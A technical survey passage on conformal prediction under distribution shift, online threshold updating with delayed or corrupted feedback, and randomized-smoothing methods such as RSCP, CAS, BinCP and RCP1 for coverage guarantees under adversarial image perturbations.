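D = ½ · average of (w − 1)² over the old population,

where w is the density ratio. If the new population contains a type of case that was absent from the old one, D is infinite, so a limit on D rules out such cases.

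The method looks for the highest threshold that any score distribution within the limit would require. This turns out not to depend on the shape of the old score distribution, because only the shares of covered and missed cases matter. If a threshold covers a share β of the old population, its coverage after the shift is at least

β − √(2Dβ(1 − β)).

The user calibrates at the level β for which this equals 1 − α. With a 90% target, β is 93.5% for D = 0.01 and 96.1% for D = 0.05. A small correction makes the guarantee hold for finite calibration sets.

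Not knowing the form of a shift leads to a higher threshold, as in the hospital whose patients changed from 80% easy and 20% hard cases to half of each. The density ratios were 0.625 for easy cases and 2.5 for hard ones. The total variation distance is 0.3, so the total-variation bound gives no finite threshold for a 90% target. The χ² divergence is 0.28, so the χ² bound requires calibrating at 98.7%. The hospital could reweight when it knew that only the mix had changed, and the resulting threshold covered 97% of easy cases and 83% of hard ones, or 94.2% of the old population.

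### Separating small movements from large ones

A new camera may alter every photograph slightly. The old and new photographs then have no images in common, so their total variation distance is 1 and their χ² divergence is infinite, even if no score moves much. Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts*, handle this with two limits. Every score may move by up to ε, and a share ρ of the cases may then change in any way at all. The threshold that protects against all such shifts is

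(1 − α + ρ) quantile of the old scores + ε.

With ε = 0, this is the total-variation rule. With ρ = 0, it protects against any shift within a *Wasserstein-∞ distance* of ε, which means that no point has to move further than ε to turn the old distribution into the new one.

To compare the rules, suppose a model predicts house prices and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of $10,000. The score is the absolute error, the target coverage is 90%, and the calibration set is large enough to ignore small-sample corrections.

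| Shift allowed for | Calibration level | Added to the threshold | Interval around the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | $0 | ± $16,400 |
| χ² divergence up to 0.01 | 93.5% | $0 | ± $18,400 |
| Total variation up to 0.05 | 95% | $0 | ± $19,600 |
| Every error grows by up to $3,000 | 90% | $3,000 | ± $19,400 |
| Errors grow by up to $3,000, and 5% of cases change arbitrarily | 95% | $3,000 | ± $22,600 |
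| Total variation of 0.10 or more | 100% | $0 | Infinite |

Under the same theory, the lowest coverage a threshold q can have after the shift is F(q − ε) − ρ, where F(t) is the share of old scores at or below t. If the developer kept the ordinary interval of $16,400 and the shift in the fifth row occurred, coverage could fall to 77%.

Each extra dollar of ε widens the interval by a dollar on either side. Raising ρ widens it slowly at first and then faster, because large errors are rare and the quantiles there lie further apart. The interval is ± $17,500 at ρ = 0.02, ± $23,300 at 0.08, ± $25,800 at 0.09 and ± $32,900 at 0.099.

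In classification, ε, the movement allowed for every score, can enlarge prediction sets more than the allowed share of arbitrary changes does. One minus the softmax probability never exceeds 1, so if the threshold is already 0.95, adding an ε of 0.05 puts every label in every set. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) measured this effect on corrupted data. Set size grew steeply with ε. It grew more gently with the share of arbitrary changes, as long as ε was small. A setting that met the coverage requirement with fairly small sets used an ε of 0.002 and allowed arbitrary changes in 2% of cases.

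### Tests on altered and real images

Aolaritei and colleagues tested their method on MNIST digits and ImageNet photographs, with a 90% coverage target. They added random noise to every pixel and replaced up to 5% of the test labels with a neighbouring label. Ordinary conformal prediction lost more coverage as the changes grew, but the two-limit and χ² methods both stayed valid. Their prediction sets were similar in size on ImageNet, while the two-limit sets were much smaller on MNIST.

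The comparison slightly favours the two-limit method, because the researchers knew what share of labels they had corrupted and could set ρ to match. They had to tune the χ² radius by trial and error, and coverage was so sensitive to the radius that they could not easily find the smallest one that worked.

They also did not prove that their ε was large enough. To work out how much a score can change from how far an image can move, one needs to know the maximum rate at which the score changes with the image. A rate that holds for all possible images is usually far too high to be useful, so they used a rate of 2, which was enough in their experiments. Defences against deliberate attacks on single inputs need a proven rate.

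They also used iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs with 182 classes. They calibrated on the same camera locations as the training data and tested on new ones, where the animals, vegetation and lighting differed. They didn't know how the shift divided into small and large movements, so they tried many combinations of ε up to 2 and ρ up to 0.02. Several reached 90% coverage, and the best of these gave about 7 labels per set. The score was the negative logarithm of the model's probability, so ε = 2 lowered the probability a label needed for inclusion by a factor of about 7.4. Larger values than 90% coverage required quickly made the sets much bigger. But they could identify the best combination only because they had labels from the new locations.

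### Where the radius comes from

Calibration data come from the old population, so an operator can't use them to estimate how far a future one will move. Unlabelled new data can't rule out a change in the labels, and an operator with enough labelled new data can recalibrate instead of choosing a radius. The radius therefore has to be based on other information.

One way to choose ρ is to look at earlier shifts. *Robust Validation* cites work by Recht and colleagues, who built a new ImageNet test set by following the original procedure. Classifiers were more than 11 percentage points less accurate on it. Accuracy is the probability of an event, so the total variation distance between the old and new distributions of labelled images must have been more than 0.11. The distance between the score distributions may have been smaller, but the example suggests that ρ = 0.05 can be too optimistic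 even when people try to reproduce the original conditions.

An operator with a long record of shifts could use it to calibrate the radius. If 19 earlier shifts and the next one are exchangeable, the next one exceeds all the earlier ones with probability at most 1/20. Using the largest earlier shift as the radius would then add at most 5 percentage points to the error rate, so a 90% guarantee would become an 85% one. *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets* (2026) develops this idea for robust optimization, with a model that predicts the radius for each new task and a safety margin calibrated on earlier tasks. Few hospitals have records of 19 comparable changes with enough labels to measure each one, and the shift caused by a new scanner may not resemble any earlier one.

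Cauchois and colleagues suggest looking for variation within the calibration data, reasoning that future data could shift at least as much as the existing data vary. Their method picks random directions in the space of inputs. Along each direction, it finds the band of inputs with the lowest coverage among those containing at least a chosen share of the calibration cases. It then raises the threshold until, in most directions, even that band has the target coverage. A faster version uses regression to find one direction in which scores rise and checks only that direction. This version is guaranteed to find the worst direction only under strong assumptions, and the researchers call their approach to estimating shifts heuristic.

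In the hospital, the program might find the hard cases and raise the threshold until it covers 90% of them and 98.5% of the easy ones. That threshold covers 96.8% of the old population, which corresponds to a χ² radius of 0.075. It also covers at least 90% of any mix of easy and hard cases. This includes the half-and-half mix, which has a divergence of 0.28, so coverage can stay on target even when a shift falls outside the radius. Coverage could still fall below 90% for a type of patient absent from the calibration data, because no search of those data can find such patients.

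Expert judgment works best when the limit has a practical meaning. An estate agent can estimate how much a model's errors might grow before the next recalibration, and a doctor can guess what share of patients might come from a clinic with unfamiliar equipment. Hardly anyone could say whether a χ² divergence of 0.01 or 0.05 is plausible, so the two-limit method is easier to use with expert estimates. Experts can still underestimate a shift they have never seen.

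A sensitivity analysis avoids choosing a single radius. The developer picks a threshold and reports how coverage could fall as the shift grows. For a threshold calibrated at 95%, the total-variation bound gives at least 93% coverage at ρ = 0.02, 90% at 0.05 and 85% at 0.10. Readers can then apply their own view of what is plausible, and the developer doesn't have to present a guess as a guarantee. For the house-price model, the developer could write:

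> On average over calibration samples, these intervals contain the sale price at least 95% of the time if the market stays as it was during calibration. If up to one sale in twenty is of a kind absent from the model's data, that rate could fall to 90%. It could fall further if errors also grow across the whole market.

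## Updating the threshold as data keep changing

Choosing a radius in advance requires guessing the size of a future shift. An operator who keeps learning the true answers can avoid this guess. For example, a utility sees each half-hour's electricity demand soon after predicting it. The operator makes the prediction sets larger after a miss and smaller after a hit, and the share of misses approaches the target for any sequence of cases. This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because useless prediction sets can also satisfy it.

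### A rule that assumes nothing about the data

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed error rate α with a level α_t that changes after every case:

α_{t+1} = α_t + γ(α − err_t),

where err_t is 1 if the set for case t missed the true label and 0 otherwise, and the user chooses the step size γ. The threshold for case t is the 1 − α_t quantile of recent scores. This is *adaptive conformal inference* (ACI). With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, a miss lowers α_t by 0.009, which makes the next set larger, and a hit raises it by 0.001. One miss cancels nine hits, so α_t has no overall trend only if 10% of the sets miss.

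The set contains every label when α_t is below 0 and none when it is above 1. This keeps α_t between −γ and 1 + γ. Each update moves it by less than γ, and once it is below 0 the complete set cannot miss, so it rises again. Above 1, the empty set always misses, so it falls. Adding up the first T updates gives

α_{T+1} = α_1 + γ(αT − number of misses),

and rearranging gives

share of misses − α = (α_1 − α_{T+1}) / (γT).

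Since α_{T+1} lies between −γ and 1 + γ, the gap is at most

(max(α_1, 1 − α_1) + γ) / (γT).

For α_1 = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, this bound is 0.091 after 1,000 cases and 0.0091 after 10,000. The 0.091 limit applies when the sets cover too often. When they cover too rarely, the share of misses can exceed 10% by at most (0.1 + 0.01)/10, or 1.1 percentage points, after 1,000 cases. The proof requires no assumptions about the data, so the result holds even if an adversary who knows α_t picks each case.

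Gibbs and Candès used the rule to predict the daily volatility of 12 stocks, with γ = 0.005 and the scores of the last 1,250 trading days. They show four stocks for which a fixed level clearly failed, including Fannie Mae in the 2008 financial crisis. ACI's coverage over two-year windows stayed within the range expected if errors were independent and each had a 10% probability.

### How useless sets can meet the guarantee

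Bastani, Gupta and colleagues point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* (2022) that returning every label 90% of the time and none otherwise also meets the coverage target here. ACI can behave similarly. Suppose each new score is higher than all earlier ones, so every finite threshold fails. Once α_t has fallen below 0, ACI returns complete sets until α_t is no longer negative. It then uses a finite threshold and misses, which lowers α_t by 0.009, and the next nine sets are complete. Coverage is then 90%, but all the informative sets miss the true label.

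Bastani and colleagues ran this test with 5,283 scores rising steadily from 0 to 0.5. With absolute error as the score and a maximum threshold of 1, ACI's intervals averaged 1.839 in width, close to the roughly 1.85 that the pattern just described would give. Intervals that exactly matched the scores would average 0.5.

Even with helpful data, a time average can hide a regular failure, such as low coverage every weekend. A tighter bound also doesn't guarantee more useful prediction sets. With γ = 1, the gap between average and target coverage after 1,000 cases is at most 0.0019, but a single miss lowers α_t by 0.9, which is usually enough to make the next set include every possible outcome.

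### Choosing how fast to react

A small step size reacts slowly to a shift, and a large one makes set sizes unstable. The best value depends on how fast the data change, which the operator doesn't know. A later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (Gibbs and Candès, 2022), runs eight copies of ACI at once, with step sizes from 0.001 to 0.128, and takes a weighted average of their levels. A copy loses weight when its recent levels fit the data badly. The method also gives every copy a small share of the total weight after each case, so a copy that did badly long ago can quickly regain influence.

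For every time interval of a length the user picks, such as 500 cases, their theorem bounds how much the average pinball loss exceeds that of the best sequence of levels in hindsight. The bound grows with how much the best level moves. With further assumptions about the scores, it also limits how far coverage strays from the target within the interval. Long-run coverage has a small bias, and slowing the weighting over time removes it but makes the method less responsive. In a simulation where the shifts suddenly became larger and later smaller again, an earlier method that gave all past performance similar weight was slow to increase its step size and never reduced it.

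If the data may settle down, the step size can shrink. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Online conformal prediction with decaying step sizes*, update the threshold q_t itself:

q_{t+1} = q_t + η_t(err_t − α).

"Online Conformal Prediction with Decaying Step Sizes" proves that with a fixed step size, coverage keeps returning to both 0% and 100%, even when the data are independent draws from one distribution. Chance eventually produces enough misses in a row to push the threshold above the highest possible score. If the step size at time t is proportional to t^(−0.6), the threshold converges to the correct quantile for such data.

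Shrinking the steps over time weakens the worst-case guarantee. For scores between 0 and 1, the bound on the coverage gap after 10,000 cases is 5 percentage points with steps of t^(−0.6), compared with 0.2 points for a fixed step of 0.05. Small steps also make the threshold slow to adjust to a late shift, so the operator may need to reset them. The guarantee still holds if resets are rare enough and the steps don't shrink too quickly.

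Angelopoulos and colleagues also found that steady coverage can result from overcorrecting. On electricity data and ImageNet photographs, coverage over windows of 1,000 cases varied less with the fixed-step method than with the best constant threshold, because the fixed-step method produced very large sets after any chance run of misses.

### Using more than hits and misses

Updating the threshold directly avoids ACI's sudden jumps to infinite intervals. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, add two components from control engineering to this update. One adjusts the threshold according to the total excess of misses so far. The other is a *scorecaster*, a second model that predicts the next threshold from patterns in past errors. Long-run coverage holds whatever the scorecaster predicts, provided either that its predictions and the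 scores are bounded or that the correction for accumulated misses can become infinite.

One test of the method used four-week forecasts of COVID-19 deaths in California, with a coverage target of 80%. Over ten weeks of the 2020–21 winter wave, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used a forecast whose intervals missed the actual number of deaths eight times. The corrected intervals missed three times. The scorecaster had data from all 50 states, so it could learn from forecast errors in other states.

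The rules above move the threshold equally far whether an interval misses narrowly or widely. In *Error-quantified Conformal Inference for Time Series*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) add a correction that grows with the distance between score and threshold, then fades at extreme distances to limit the effect of any one outlier. They compared their method, ECI, with earlier ones on real data with a 90% coverage target. Each cell gives coverage, average width and median width. Prophet is a forecasting model that adds up trend, seasonal and holiday effects, and an autoregressive model predicts from the last few values.

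| Method | Amazon share price, autoregressive | Electricity demand, Prophet | Electricity demand, autoregressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACI | 89.8%, infinite, 13.8 | 90.1%, infinite, 0.443 | 90.1%, infinite, 0.105 |
| Threshold update, fixed step | 89.9%, 19.1, 15.0 | 89.8%, 0.433, 0.435 | 90.0%, 0.133, 0.115 |
| Threshold update, decaying step | 89.7%, 20.2, 14.0 | 90.1%, 0.531, 0.521 | 90.1%, 0.122, 0.099 |
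| PID control with scorecaster | 89.6%, 59.2, 37.9 | 90.1%, 0.207, 0.177 | 90.0%, 0.434, 0.432 |
| ECI | 89.5%, 17.1, 12.7 | 90.0%, 0.384, 0.382 | 90.0%, 0.117, 0.098 |

Every method's coverage came within half a percentage point of the target, so the methods differed meaningfully only in the width of their prediction sets. When Prophet was the forecaster, the scorecaster produced sets less than half as wide as the fixed-step method's, because Prophet's errors were predictable and the scorecaster had extra data, such as prices in a neighbouring state. When the forecaster was the autoregressive model, whose errors were less predictable, the scorecaster more than tripled the width. Angelopoulos and colleagues had warned that a scorecaster adds noise when the errors contain no pattern.

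ECI did best or nearly best in the two autoregressive columns. But Wu and colleagues report each earlier method at its best learning rate, which an operator would not know in advance.

### Groups in an adversarial sequence

Unlike these methods, Bastani and colleagues' MVP guarantees coverage for each group in any given list, even when the groups overlap. It is an online counterpart of Jung and colleagues' batch algorithms. MVP scales the scores to between 0 and 1 and divides that range into bands, 40 in most of the experiments. For each combination of group and band, it tracks how far the number of covered cases is above or below 90% of all cases in that combination.

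For a new person, the program combines the tallies of all the person's groups, giving large imbalances extra weight. It then finds two neighbouring bands, one with too many hits and one with too few, and randomly picks one of two thresholds on either side of their boundary. The two thresholds are so close that the result, hit or miss, is almost certainly the same for both. That result would improve the balance in one band and worsen it in the other, and the program sets the probabilities so that these effects cancel on average, whatever the adversary does. If every band has too many hits, the program uses the lowest threshold, and if every band has too few, it uses the highest.

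Coverage must approach 90% within each band, which rules out the trick of mixing complete and empty sets. The proof assumes that scores don't pile up at a single value, which adding a little random noise can ensure. The expected coverage gap for a combination of group and band shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of times it has occurred. But with 20 groups and 40 bands, the bound on this gap is uninformative until a combination has occurred more than 100,000 times. Bastani and colleagues think their analysis is too pessimistic about the effect of having many groups and bands.

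Their experiments support this. In one, they predicted the volatility of AMD shares over 20 years, defined 20 overlapping groups of trading days (every day, every second day and so on up to every twentieth) and added a different random disturbance to the returns for each group. MVP's coverage was close to 90% in all 20 groups. ACI's was close to 90% across all days but too low in most of the other groups, in some by 10% to 20%. MVP also came close to the target for seven overlapping groups by race and sex in California census data, although those cases arrived in random order. On the steadily rising scores, MVP's intervals averaged 0.526 in width, less than a third of ACI's.

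MVP is less suitable when the threshold must move up and down quickly. In Gibbs and Candès's later simulations, it worked well on stable data but hardly adapted to gradual drift or sudden jumps. Its tallies give old cases the same weight as recent ones, so a band with a long record of hits needs many misses before MVP stops using it.

### Late, missing and false feedback

All these rules require the true label, or at least a report of whether the set contained it. In medicine, that report may arrive weeks later. Suppose a hospital keeps one ACI level with γ = 0.01 and updates it whenever a biopsy result arrives. A new scanner causes half the sets to miss the true label, and 100 results are outstanding before the first miss is reported. Those results alone lower α_t by 0.4, from 0.1 to −0.3. The program then needs at least 300 hits before it can give an informative set again. *Online Conformal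 Prediction Methods for Sequential Loss Minimization* (2026) describes this overshoot and gives a coverage guarantee that requires a limit on the number of predictions awaiting labels. *Online Conformal Prediction for Non-Exchangeable Panel Data* (2026) proves that if labels arrive up to D rounds late, the step-size terms in its guarantee grow by a factor of D.

El Halabi and Brandt (2026), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback*, analyse a version that keeps separate levels. With a delay of ten steps, cases 1, 11, 21 and so on share one level, and cases 2, 12, 22 and so on share another. Each sequence follows the ordinary update rule. For γ = 0.01 and a starting level of 0.1, the coverage gap after 10,000 cases is at most 0.091, the same bound as after 1,000 cases without a delay.

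How much a delay matters in practice also depends on how long past errors remain informative. If the correlation between errors falls by 5% with each step, about 60% of it remains after ten steps, but if it falls by 40%, less than 1% remains. In El Halabi and Brandt's simulations, the ratio of the delay to the time that errors remain informative explained interval quality well when the errors themselves were correlated. It was less useful when only the sizes of the errors were correlated, or when the data switched between regimes.

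Sometimes the correct label is never revealed. For example, when a shopper leaves without picking a product from a list, the only feedback is that the list missed the right one. ACI can still update, because it needs to know only whether the set contained the label. Methods that compare several step sizes need the label itself to calculate how other thresholds would have performed. *Online Conformal Prediction with Adversarial Semi-bandit Feedback via Regret Minimization* (2026) develops a method for this situation that aims for long-run coverage even when an adversary reacts to earlier sets. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the program receives the label only in rounds when it requests it.

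Selective labels are harder to handle. If a hospital biopsies only suspicious moles, ACI keeps coverage on target for those moles, but coverage for the others remains unknown.

False reports bias coverage even when they are random. Suppose each report is wrong with probability p. The threshold settles where the reported error rate equals α, so the true error rate e satisfies

e(1 − p) + (1 − e)p = α, or e = (α − p)/(1 − 2p).

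With a 90% target, true coverage rises to 94.4% when 5% of reports are false. It reaches 100% when 10% are false, because hits falsely reported as misses use up the whole 10% error allowance. An attacker who reports misses as hits lowers true coverage instead. If these false hits make up 5% of all cases, true coverage settles at 85%.

*Online Conformal Prediction with Corrupted Feedback* (Wang, Zecchin and Simeone, 2026) found the predicted excess coverage and larger sets on CIFAR-100 photographs with random false reports. One of its two remedies ignores impossible reports. If the threshold is above the highest possible score, the set contains every label, so a reported miss must be false. This filter can't detect false reports at ordinary thresholds. The other remedy adds an active correction for false feedback. In the experiment, both remedies brought coverage close to 90% with much smaller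 sets than the uncorrected method.

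## Guaranteeing coverage under attack with randomized smoothing

Online updating helps only after prediction sets have missed the correct answer. If someone alters a single photograph before it reaches the model, there may be no later case to recover on, so the developer has to allow for the alteration in advance.

### What the attacker may do

In the usual threat model, the calibration data are clean. A new image x arrives that is exchangeable with them, and an attacker then replaces it with any image within a distance r. The distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel values. The attacker may know the model, the threshold and the correct label. The developer wants

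P(true label is in the set for every image within distance r of x) ≥ 1 − α.

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.25 lets an attacker change each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by 0.0045, about one brightness level out of 255. The attacker could instead change a single value by a quarter of its range.

Adversarial changes to an input can break an ordinary conformal guarantee. In *Robust Conformal Prediction with a Single Binary Certificate*, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2025) attacked ordinary prediction sets on CIFAR-10, and coverage fell almost to zero even at very small perturbation radii.

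### Two places to allow for the attack

Most defences in this section bound how much an attack can change a label's score, then enlarge the prediction sets enough to allow for that change. The developer can do this in two places.

The threshold stays the same at test time. For each candidate label, the program calculates the lowest score the label could have had before the attack, and includes the label in the prediction set if that score is at or below the threshold. Any label in the clean image's set is therefore also in the attacked image's set, so coverage is at least as high as without the attack.

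Alternatively, the program can calculate the highest score an attack could give the true label of each calibration image, and set the threshold from these worst-case scores in the usual way. The new image's worst-case score is exchangeable with them, so it is within the threshold with probability at least 1 − α, and the score after the actual attack can't be higher. This version needs one bound per calibration image, whereas the test-time version needs one per label for every new image, or 1,000 for each ImageNet photograph.

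The calibration version can also be used to check an existing threshold. The share of calibration images whose worst-case score stays within that threshold indicates how much coverage would remain under attack.

If an attacked image is within distance r of the clean one, the clean image is also within r of the attacked one. This symmetry can fail for other data. Suppose a record lists which words a document contains, and the attacker may add one word and delete three. Recovering the clean record may then take three additions and one deletion, so a bound computed at test time has to swap the two limits.

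### How noise limits the attacker

The two-limit method for distribution shift lacked a useful proven limit on how fast a score can change with the image. *Randomized smoothing* provides one by averaging the model's output over many copies of the image, each with its own random noise added to every pixel.

Let the noise be Gaussian with standard deviation σ, and take any yes/no property of an image, such as whether the true label's score is below 0.72. Suppose a share p of the noisy copies have this property. After an attack of size r, the share must lie between

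Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ) and Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) + r/σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is at most z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse.

The lower limit can be proved using each noisy copy's position z along the line from the clean image, at z = 0, to the attacked image, at z = r. The noise is the same in all directions, so the two images' copies differ only in their distribution of z. A copy at position z is exp((rz − r²/2)/σ²) times as likely to come from the attacked image as from the clean one. This factor grows with z, so the share of copies with the property falls furthest if the property holds for all copies with z below some cut-off t and no others. For these to make up a share p of the clean image's copies, t must be σΦ⁻¹(p). The attacked image's copies are centred on r, so the share of them below t is Φ((t − r)/σ), which is the lower limit. The same calculation gives the upper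 limit if the property instead holds only for the copies with the highest z.

With σ = 0.5 and r = 0.25, r/σ is 0.5, so a share of 90% can fall as low as 78.3% or rise as high as 96.3%, and a share of 99% can fall as low as 96.6%. The formula doesn't depend on the number of pixels or on the model. The same limits hold for the average of any score between 0 and 1. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used this reasoning to certify that a classifier's top label can't change within a given radius.

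At σ = 0.5, a typical noisy copy of a CIFAR-10 image lies about 28 units from the original, over 100 times the attacker's limit. The classifier therefore has to be trained on noisy images.

### RSCP and the error it left out

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) was the first paper to combine smoothing with conformal prediction. Its method, RSCP, averages a label's score over the noise and applies Φ⁻¹ to the average. The limits above imply that an attack can raise the result by at most r/σ, so RSCP calibrates as usual and adds r/σ to the threshold.

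Suppose calibration on clean images gives a threshold of 0.72 for the average score. Since Φ⁻¹(0.72) = 0.58 and r/σ = 0.5, the new threshold is Φ(1.08) = 0.86. If the score is one minus the softmax probability, a label now enters the set when its average probability is at least 0.14, instead of 0.28.

*Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (Yan, Romano and Weng, 2024) tested RSCP against attacks on CIFAR-10 with r = 0.125 and a 90% coverage target. The attacked images' prediction sets contained the true label 93.5% of the time with the simple softmax score and 95.7% with APS, both above the target. These results cover only the attacks tested, while a certificate is meant to hold against future attacks too.

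No one can average a neural network's output over all possible noise, so in practice the program averages over a few hundred noisy copies of each image. RSCP's certificate didn't account for the resulting error. The threshold depends on every calibration image, so the error bounds for all of them would have to hold at once. With 10,000 images and 99.9% confidence for each, Yan and colleagues calculate that the chance of this would be about 0.005%.

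Their repair, RSCP+, treats the average over the sampled copies as the score itself. It is random, but it is calculated in the same way for calibration and test images, so exchangeability holds and the calibration scores need no correction. Only the new image does, once before the attack and once after it. By Hoeffding's inequality, an average over N copies exceeds the true average by more than

b = √(ln(1/β) / (2N))

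with probability at most β, and the same limit applies to falling short of it. The program includes a label if its sampled average is at most

Φ(Φ⁻¹(q + b) + r/σ) + b,

where q is the threshold calibrated at 1 − α + 2β to pay for the two possible failures.

With 256 copies and β = 0.001, b is 0.116. If q is 0.72, the limit is 1.05. No score exceeds 1, so every prediction set contains every label. At r/σ = 0.5, this happens whenever q is above about 0.64. In the experiments, the corrected version of RSCP listed all 10 labels on CIFAR-10, all 100 on CIFAR-100 and all 1,000 on ImageNet.

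To make the prediction sets useful again, Yan and colleagues changed the score before smoothing it. They rank each score among those of 500 held-out examples and pass the rank through a steep S-shaped curve centred on the 90th percentile. A score at the 89th percentile becomes 0.02 and one at the 91st becomes 0.98. The order of the labels' scores stays the same, so ordinary conformal prediction would be unaffected. But after smoothing, fewer cases tend to have scores just above the threshold, so raising the threshold adds fewer labels.

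With this transformation and r = 0.125, the average CIFAR-10 set fell from 10 labels to 2.29. Using 4,096 noisy copies instead of 256 reduced it to 1.82. Training the classifier's last layer to account for the smoothing step shrank CIFAR-100 sets from 26.1 labels to 18.3, but made no difference on CIFAR-10 with the same score.

With Hoeffding's inequality, the transformed softmax score still gave sets of all 1,000 labels on ImageNet at r = 0.25. Switching to Bernstein's inequality, which gives a smaller error when the scores vary little, reduced the average set to 59 labels, with a standard deviation of 136 across 50 random splits. Those figures are consistent with one split returning every label and the other 49 averaging about 40, so an operator could still get a useless threshold by chance.

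### Using the whole distribution of scores

A limit based only on a score's average over noisy copies ignores how the score varies between copies. Suppose half of the copies score 0.4 and half score 0.6, so the average is 0.5. At r/σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.69, which the average could reach only if the copies had scored 0 and 1. An attack can raise the share of copies scoring 0.6 from 50% to at most 69%, so if 0.4 and 0.6 are the only possible scores, the average can't exceed 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.69 = 0.54.

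*Robust Yet Efficient Conformal Prediction Sets* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2024) bases its method, CAS, on this observation. CAS divides the range of scores into narrow bins, applies the smoothing limit to the share of copies that score below each boundary, and sums the results to bound the average score. It also works on sparse binary data such as word lists, and a variant protects against tampered calibration data.

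CAS gave smaller sets than RSCP at every radius and coverage level tested, on both image and graph data, and the advantage grew with the radius. However, its main results left out the correction for sampling error and used 10,000 noisy copies per input. With the correction on CIFAR-10, CAS's sets stayed fairly small, while RSCP's grew to nearly all ten labels at large radii. On ImageNet, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski later found that corrected CAS with 2,000 copies returned all 1,000 labels at a 90% coverage target, and they had to lower the target to 85% to make a comparison possible.

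### One certificate for every image

Zargarbashi and Bojchevski's method, BinCP, records only whether a label's score on each noisy copy of an image is at or below a cut-off. The user picks a share of copies, such as 60%. A calibration image passes if its true label scores at or below the cut-off on at least that share of its noisy copies. Calibration finds the lowest cut-off at which enough images pass. With 1,000 calibration images and a 90% target, 901 must pass.

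On a clean image, the true label then scores below the cut-off on at least 60% of noisy copies with probability at least 90%. An attack can reduce a 60% share to no less than Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.6) − 0.5) ≈ 40%, so the program includes every label that scores below the cut-off on at least 40% of copies. Because this limit depends only on the share, the same calculation works for all images and labels, and the test-time and calibration-time versions are identical.

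The 40% figure assumes the shares are known exactly, and sampling error lowers it further. The error in a share of yes/no outcomes has an exact binomial bound, which is usually narrower than the bounds available for averages. In one comparison, the binomial bound with 100 copies had a smaller error than Bernstein's with 250. On CIFAR-10, about 150 copies were enough to produce useful sets. Unlike RSCP and CAS, BinCP also accepts scores with no upper limit, such as a network's raw outputs.

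BinCP reduces set size most at high coverage targets, where sampling error has the greatest effect. With σ = r = 0.25, a 90% target and 2,000 copies for both methods, CAS averaged 2.79 labels per set and BinCP averaged 2.39. At a 95% target, CAS averaged 6.75 and BinCP 3.30.

BinCP is also less sensitive than CAS to a mismatch between the noise used in training and in prediction, although the mismatch still makes its prediction sets much larger. When a classifier trained with σ = 0.12 was used with noise of σ = 0.25, the prediction sets at r = 0.25 contained all ten labels under CAS and 6.3 on average under BinCP.

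### A single noisy copy

Even 150 passes through a large network are too many for some uses. RCP1, the method in *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2025), needs only one per image. It adds noise once to each calibration image and once to the new image, then runs ordinary conformal prediction at a stricter level. Because it doesn't estimate an average, it has no sampling error to correct.

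The smoothing limit can be applied to coverage itself. For fixed calibration data and a fixed new image, let β be the probability, over fresh noise, that the prediction set contains the true label. This is the average of a yes/no property over noisy copies, so an attack cannot reduce it below Φ(Φ⁻¹(β) − r/σ).

β differs between images, and conformal prediction guarantees only its average. The lower limit is a convex function of β, so average coverage under attack is at least the limit at the average β. For example, at r/σ = 0.5, the limit is 78.3% if every image has 90% coverage. If half the images have 100% coverage and half have 80%, their limits are 100% and 63.4%, which average 81.7%.

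To guarantee 90% coverage under attack, the user needs clean coverage of Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.9) + 0.5), or 96.3%. With 1,000 calibration images, the threshold moves from the 901st score to the 964th. The same calculation works for numerical predictions, since an interval either contains the true value or doesn't.

RCP1 gives a different kind of guarantee from RSCP, CAS and BinCP. With exact averages, those three methods ensure that if the clean image's set contains the true label, so does the set for every permitted attack on that image. RCP1 ensures that, for each permitted attack, the set contains the true label with 90% probability, averaged over images, calibration data and noise. Under RCP1, a label in the clean image's set may drop out after the attack just because the new noise draw is different.

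The guarantee therefore requires the attacker to choose the altered image before the noise is drawn. If the program always reuses the same noise and the attacker knows it, the attacker can tailor an image to that noise, and Zargarbashi and colleagues acknowledge that coverage can then fail. The sampled versions of the other methods also need unpredictable noise, because their error bounds assume it.

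An attacker may be able to resubmit an image until the prediction set omits the right label. If an attacked image has 90% coverage and each attempt uses fresh noise, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Resubmission helps much less against BinCP, which averages out the noise over many copies. RCP1 does not do this, so its set sizes for a given image also vary more from run to run. An operator should limit resubmissions or return the first answer each time.

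### Set sizes compared

The next table compares the methods at σ = 0.5, r = 0.25 and a 90% coverage target. The RSCP and RSCP+ figures come from Yan and colleagues, and the CAS and BinCP figures with 2,000 copies come from Zargarbashi and Bojchevski. The others come from the RCP1 experiments. Coverage is for unattacked images unless noted otherwise.

| Benchmark and method | Noisy copies per image | Average set size | Coverage |
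|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, RSCP without correction | 256 | 3.30 | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10, RSCP+ | 256 | 10 | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, RSCP+ with transformed score | 256 | 3.27 | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10, CAS | 2,000 | 3.27 | 97.4% |
| CIFAR-10, BinCP | 2,000 | 2.84 | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-10, BinCP | 150 | About 3.8 | Not reported |
| CIFAR-10, RCP1 | 1 | 3.74 | 96.6% |
| ImageNet, RSCP without correction | Not stated | 16.6 | 94.1% under attack |
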